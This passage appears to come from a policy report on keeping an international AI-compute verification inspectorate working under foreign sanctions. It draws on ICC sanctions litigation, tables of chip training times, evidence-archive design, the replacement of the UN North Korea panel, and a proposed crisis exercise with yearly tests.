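| *DAWN v. Trump*, Manhattan | Two advocacy groups and two individuals | About three months | Temporary protection, extended to others after four months | Anyone giving or receiving speech-based services |
| *Prost v. Trump*, Manhattan | Three ICC judges | Five months | Injunction refused; one claim continues | Nobody so far |
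| Four organisations' case, Manhattan | Human Rights Watch and three others | None by 9 October 2026 | Pending at that date | Potentially everyone under sanctions |

The last case could help the ICC most. Human Rights Watch sued on 11 August 2026 together with the Center for Constitutional Rights, the Open Society Institute and a Quaker organisation, the American Friends Service Committee. The four requested an injunction on 1 September. They want the court to strike down the sanctions entirely, partly so they can work with Palestinian partners again (Center for Constitutional Rights' *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. Trump, et al*). Because the United States used the same programme to list the ICC, a complete victory would remove the legal basis for that listing too. Furman's ruling against the three judges makes such a victory less likely. It would not bind another district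 judge, but the government can cite it against any argument that the order exceeds the statute.

A court can end a whole programme that a president has imposed under the emergency statute. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs, and struck down Trump's tariffs on most trading partners. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), the trade court had first ruled against them on 28 May 2025, so the appeals took about nine months. The decision shows that American courts will overrule a president on a policy he cares about. It is less useful to a sanctioned body, because the statute explicitly lets a president block foreigners' property but never mentions tariffs.

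No court has yet ended a programme of sanctions on the ICC. The 2020 programme ended because voters replaced the president.

### What an AI inspectorate could expect

The free-speech rulings would help an AI inspectorate keep its American advisers. Universities and research groups could prepare by recording what help they give the inspectorate and what they would have to stop if the United States listed it. Judges relied on that kind of detail in the professors' cases, and the claimants could file within days.

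The rulings would probably protect an adviser who explains how to interpret a chip's power use, because that is speech, but not one who lends the inspectors a sensor. Payment is also risky, since the order bans Americans from accepting funds from a listed body. Unpaid advice would be safer, especially if kept separate from any sale of equipment or software.

A more careful government could also write a narrower ban. Torresen criticised the ICC order for covering help with investigations that did not threaten Americans or their allies. An order that banned only help with inspections of American companies would fit the government's stated purpose much better, but it would still block the advice an AI inspectorate most needed.

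In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a similar ban, which prohibited even training terrorist groups in peaceful methods. The Court relied on evidence that any support furthered the groups' violence. The government offered Judge Furman no comparable evidence about the ICC. It might find such evidence against an inspectorate that collected American companies' training code, and judges tend to defer to officials on national security.

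Litigation is a poor way to recover frozen money. The three ICC judges waited five months for a ruling that left their accounts frozen. In a complete five-month cut-off, the hypothetical inspectorate would need 35 million euros for essential work, 8 million more than its planned reserve. Winning in court would not oblige a European bank to reopen an account, and a bank might reasonably wait for the appeal, given how quickly Albanese's listing was restored.

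The inspectorate should still sue if it has a good claim, because a win could help later and the government might have to disclose why it acted. Its staff rules should let listed employees bring their own cases, so they do not have to rely on relatives to sue, as Albanese did. Before suing in its own name, the inspectorate would need advice on whether this would weaken its own immunity from suit.

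### If the coercing state were China or Russia

Such challenges depend on judges who can rule against their own government. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so an inspectorate could hardly expect them to overturn a measure that the party's leaders wanted. Its Chinese advisers would have far less protection than Furman gave Americans.

In Russia, a lawsuit might put the claimant in danger. Helping the ICC is already a crime there, so a Russian expert who asked a court for permission to continue would be confessing to it. An inspectorate facing pressure from either country should assume that it will lose its advisers there as soon as their government objects, and should train people elsewhere to do the same work.

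## Keeping verification going when sanctions take effect

A lawsuit against sanctions takes months, while a large data centre could finish a prohibited training run in little more than a day. An inspectorate under sanctions therefore has to keep some work going without a break and can let other work wait. The four most important functions are recording what happens at monitored sites, getting inspectors into them, storing evidence securely and reporting to members.

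### How long each function can lapse

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, running at half their theoretical speed, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which a developer must report a training run. The same chips would need two years to reach 10^24, the level the draft bans. The next table extends these figures to larger clusters, assuming that ten times as many chips take a tenth of the time.

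| H100 chips | Time to the reporting level | Time to the banned level |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Large clusters lose some speed because chips have to wait for one another, so the times in the lower rows are somewhat too short. Crossing the banned level once would not be a catastrophe, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. A longer gap in verification is much more dangerous, because 10,000 chips could perform about 26 times the banned number of operations in 30 days.

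When sanctions take effect, the first priority is to keep the monitoring devices recording. If the cameras, power meters and network monitors at a large site stop working, inspectors may never find out what the chips did. If the devices keep recording but cannot send their data, inspectors can read it later and discover any violation then. Such a delay is a serious loss, because the developer may already have copied the finished model, but late discovery is far better than none. Every sensor therefore needs its own memory, backup power and a seal that shows tampering.

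Inspectors also have to check that chips have not left a declared site. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members update their chip registers every 90 days. About 130 diverted H100s, worth some $4 million at 2025 prices, could finish a banned training run in that time. Intelligence services could probably find a hidden site with 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000, and think finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

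| Function | Longest tolerable lapse | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recording at large sites | Hours | 10,000 chips need 28 hours for a banned run |
| Urgent warnings to members | One day | Members cannot stop a run they have not heard about |
| Inspectors' access | About a week | 1,000 diverted chips need 12 days |
| Copying recordings to secure storage | Until the sensors' memory fills, perhaps a month | The originals survive on site |
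| Routine reports | A few months | The IAEA draws its conclusions about once a year |

The lapses in this table are judgements based on the training times, and they would shrink if AI methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability have fallen by two-thirds each year. If their proposed ban on research into better methods failed, an equally capable version of a model that takes 28 hours to train would take about nine hours a year later.

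Members could gain time by making the chips less useful for training. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If inspectors had replaced the fast cables with slow ones and sealed them before losing access, a data centre could still serve its customers but would struggle to train large models. This would work less well if developers learned to train efficiently over slow connections. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training spread across several data centres will become almost as efficient as training in one.

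### Backups that members can provide

A member can lend the body an inspector and keep paying the salary directly, so the money never passes through the body's accounts. The main risk is divided loyalty, because an inspector who expects to return to a ministry may hesitate to embarrass it. Teams drawn from at least three members would make it harder for one government to soften a finding.

Members can lend equipment in the same way. If a government buys and owns the sensors, the supplier deals with that government rather than with a listed body, although American suppliers might still refuse. But a government could secretly build a way to blank the picture into a camera it supplies. No member should therefore provide the devices that monitor its own data centres, and two members that distrust each other could each install their own devices side by side.

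Evidence needs copies in several countries, which could work like this:

1. Each sensor encrypts its recordings and signs them with a digital key.
2. The body sends copies to archives in three member states.
3. Every day it also sends all members a fingerprint of the new recordings, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them.
4. Three officials from different countries each hold part of the decryption key, and any two of them can unlock the archive.

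An archive's host could not read its copy alone, and the fingerprints would reveal a forged recording without disclosing any company's secrets. But every extra copy is another target for thieves, and two dishonest key holders could open the archive together.

National intelligence services might find undeclared buildings, but they could not replace the sensors in declared ones. Harack and colleagues say that satellite images and spying can show the broad outline of a country's investment in chips and power, but are of limited use for learning what the chips compute. Members without large intelligence services would also have to trust the findings of those that have them.

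Public information is cheaper to gather, and anyone can check it. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes an IAEA database that collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day keeping it in order. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a public version for AI without permission from any state or developer. If a university ran it, sanctions on the inspectorate would not shut it down. But a database alone would miss much of what declarations and inspections reveal.

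### What replaced the UN panel on North Korea

States have already had to replace one international monitor at short notice. In 2009 the Security Council set up a panel to report on violations of its sanctions against North Korea. RUSI's *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* explains that the UN Secretary-General appointed the panel's eight independent experts, who wrote two main reports a year. The panel's mandate lasted only a year at a time. Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024 and the panel stopped work on 30 April, according to Green, Gowan and Ungar of the Crisis Group, which studies conflicts.

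Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN in October 2024. It published its first report in May 2025, more than a year after the UN panel closed, and its third in September 2026. The panel would have produced four or five in the same period.

The new team has kept much of the substance. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers abroad, in at least 17 countries. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gives only the upper figure. That figure is nearly three times the lower one, perhaps because outsiders can see little of the workplaces in China and Russia, where nearly all the workers are.

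The replacement may be better in one respect. Russia and China could keep violations by their own companies out of the panel's public reports, as *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (38 North, 2025) points out, but they have no such power over the new team. In *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (38 North, 2024), a former coordinator of the panel argued that monitoring could work best outside the UN because of the UN's political deadlock and timid bureaucracy.

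A Japanese former member of the panel told Voice of America's Korean service that the panel's letters to governments and companies carried the Security Council's authority, and that some stopped a violation before it happened. Governments also lost reports they could cite as neutral, and now have to rely on information from mainly Western states. Nobody outside the new team knows when its next report will come or what it will cover. The team has partly replaced the letters by warning 35 countries before publishing its 2026 report and printing replies that contained new information.

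The Russian and Chinese experts' objections had also been useful, because a finding that survived them was more convincing. 38 North warned in 2025 that without such objections, the team's members might make accusations for political purposes, or treat China leniently to protect their trade with it.

Russia says the new team has no legitimate mandate, and North Korea calls its work illegal. These complaints are weak evidence of how much legitimacy was lost in the change, since Russia also attacked the old panel while its own expert served on it, and North Korea rejects the UN sanctions themselves. The cooperation of neutral governments would be a better measure. 38 North expected most of them to ignore the team's requests, but thought multinational companies would take notice for fear of losing access to Western finance. Governments that already wanted to act do use the team's work. In October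 2026 the eleven governments and the EU cited its findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions, as The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports.

The North Korea panel is only a partial parallel for an AI verification body, because it lost its mandate rather than its bank account, and its replacement works mostly from government information and public sources. A successor to an AI verification body would also have to take over seals, sensors, decryption keys and the right to enter data centres. If members began negotiating this transfer only after the first body had failed, a delay as long as the one over North Korea would leave the largest sites unmonitored for hundreds of times longer than a banned training run takes.

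The treaty should name a successor to the inspectorate in advance and allow a fixed number of members, perhaps five, to activate it. Access rights and evidence should pass to the successor automatically. The inspectorate's own mandate should not depend on renewal by powerful states, because a single veto could end it without any sanctions. Vetoes have ended the UN panel on Iran, according to a British government statement listed by Newsroom America.

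### National verification from the start

Scher and colleagues' draft relies less on a successor, because the United States and China would each run their own verification alongside the central body. Both governments would interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Article IX of the ISIA treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* gives these tasks to the agency's own staff, so sanctions on the agency could stop this work. National verification has a precedent in the American and Soviet missile treaties of 1987 and 1991, which left much of the checking to the two governments.

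This resilience would make other members less independent. If the central body stopped working, Japan or Brazil, for example, would have to rely on American and Chinese accounts, which might contradict each other. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would still need the consent of both powers on the council. And if one of them left the treaty and turned hostile, the other would still have its inspectors, but they would lose access to the most important sites.

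A treaty of middle powers could borrow the useful part of this design by keeping a single inspectorate while three or four members trained national teams on the same sensors and sent them on some of its inspections every year. Those teams could then take over without learning the equipment in a crisis.

### A twelve-month exercise

The hypothetical inspectorate with a budget of 120 million euros can work through a sanctions crisis on paper. Suppose a non-member state with the financial reach of the United States sanctions its director and two other officials on 1 March. The inspectorate's main bank closes its accounts in the second week. On 1 September the non-member state sanctions the inspectorate itself and issues a 180-day wind-down licence that ends on 28 February. This timetable is deliberately faster than the ICC's, where 20 months passed between the first listing and the listing of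 the court itself.

| Event | Warning sign | Decision | Who takes it | What fails without preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: officials listed | A sanctions order aimed at the body's work | Give the director's staff and payment powers to a deputy | The deputy, under a standing order | American staff stop work and payments await a signature |
| Week 2: bank closes accounts | Slow payments and questions about the listed officials | Pay salaries and travel from a second bank | The finance director | Staff miss their pay and inspectors cannot travel |
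| 1 September: body listed | Sanctions on the head of the body, and a host government making preparations | Move inspectors to members' payrolls and data to the backup archives | The council, within 48 hours | American suppliers leave before replacements are ready |
| 28 February: licence ends | No extension by the new year, and suppliers giving notice | Continue with a smaller body or activate the successor | The number of members fixed in the treaty | Sensors go unread and members must switch off lawful chips |

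The ICC has handled the first step both well and badly. After the United States sanctioned the prosecutor Fatou Bensouda in 2020, she handed personnel management to others and separated American staff from her work. Brenda Hollis, a former ICC prosecutor, says in WTOP News' *Despite Trump sanctions, ICC staff and advocates vow to fight on* (2025) that neither the court nor Karim Khan did this when he was listed in 2025. Hollis was openly frustrated with Khan, but Eric Iverson needed a licence to work under him, which supports her account. The deputy who takes over from a sanctioned official should therefore not be a US person. Hollis later founded an association of prosecutors that negotiated a licence for its members, whatever their nationality. An inspectorate's staff could form such an association before anyone is listed.

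The second week of the exercise is probably the hardest. A sanctions order may give months of warning, but a bank can close an account within days. If salaries are due on 25 March, the finance director has less than three weeks to pay everyone another way. The second bank must therefore already hold about 7 million euros, enough for a month's essential spending, and the account details of all staff and regular suppliers.

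Sanctions on the whole body are less likely to come as a surprise. The United States listed the ICC's president seven weeks before it listed the court, and the Netherlands had been preparing for weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). Working at the court did not by itself put employees on the sanctions list, according to the National Law Review. The inspectorate should give each employee a letter explaining this to their bank, since a clerk may assume that all staff are listed.

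While the licence lasts, the council should first obtain items that have no other supplier, such as the chip makers' latest certificates and firmware lists, and then spare chips and sensors. Members can pay the following year's dues in early January, almost two months before the licence ends. But the sanctioning government may shorten the licence, so the council should aim to finish everything else by 30 November, halfway through the licence period.

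The last decision is the most political, and the body's managers should not make it alone, because they would be deciding whether to close their own employer. A fixed rule would help. The successor would take over if the inspectorate could not read the sensors at its largest sites, or send inspectors to them, for seven days in a row. The treaty should also let members keep lawful chips running for a limited time, perhaps 60 days, as long as the sensors are still recording and slow cables are in place. Otherwise the sanctions would shut down the members' data centres before the successor could start work.

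### A yearly test

An inspectorate cannot know whether its second bank works without using it. The pass marks below are proposals. Those for recording and access follow from the training times, and the others are judgements about what staff and members could tolerate.

| Function | Test | Proposed pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay all staff without the main bank | Within five days |
| Recording | Cut the data link to several large sites | No recording gap longer than one hour, and data readable elsewhere within 24 hours |
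| Access | Send inspectors to a site chosen by lot, without American cards or booking services | At the gate within 36 hours |
| Leadership | Remove the director and all US persons from decisions | A deputy approves an inspection within 12 hours |
| Evidence | Rebuild the archive from a copy in another state | Within 48 hours, with every fingerprint matching |
| Urgent warnings | Contact members without the usual email or cloud service | All members reached within 24 hours |
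| Succession | Have national teams from three members take over one site | Within 14 days |

The test should use real payments and real trips, because a bank that has agreed to help may still stop the first transfer. It should also combine several failures, because inspectors might reach a site when only the director is missing, but not when the main bank has also closed the account that pays for their flights.

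Observers from two member states should choose the test date in secret, because staff will prepare for a date they know. The full results would show an opponent where to apply pressure, so members could receive only a list of passes and failures, while the details stay with the observers and the people who have to fix the problems. If the body fails on recording, access or pay, it should repeat that part of the test within 90 days.
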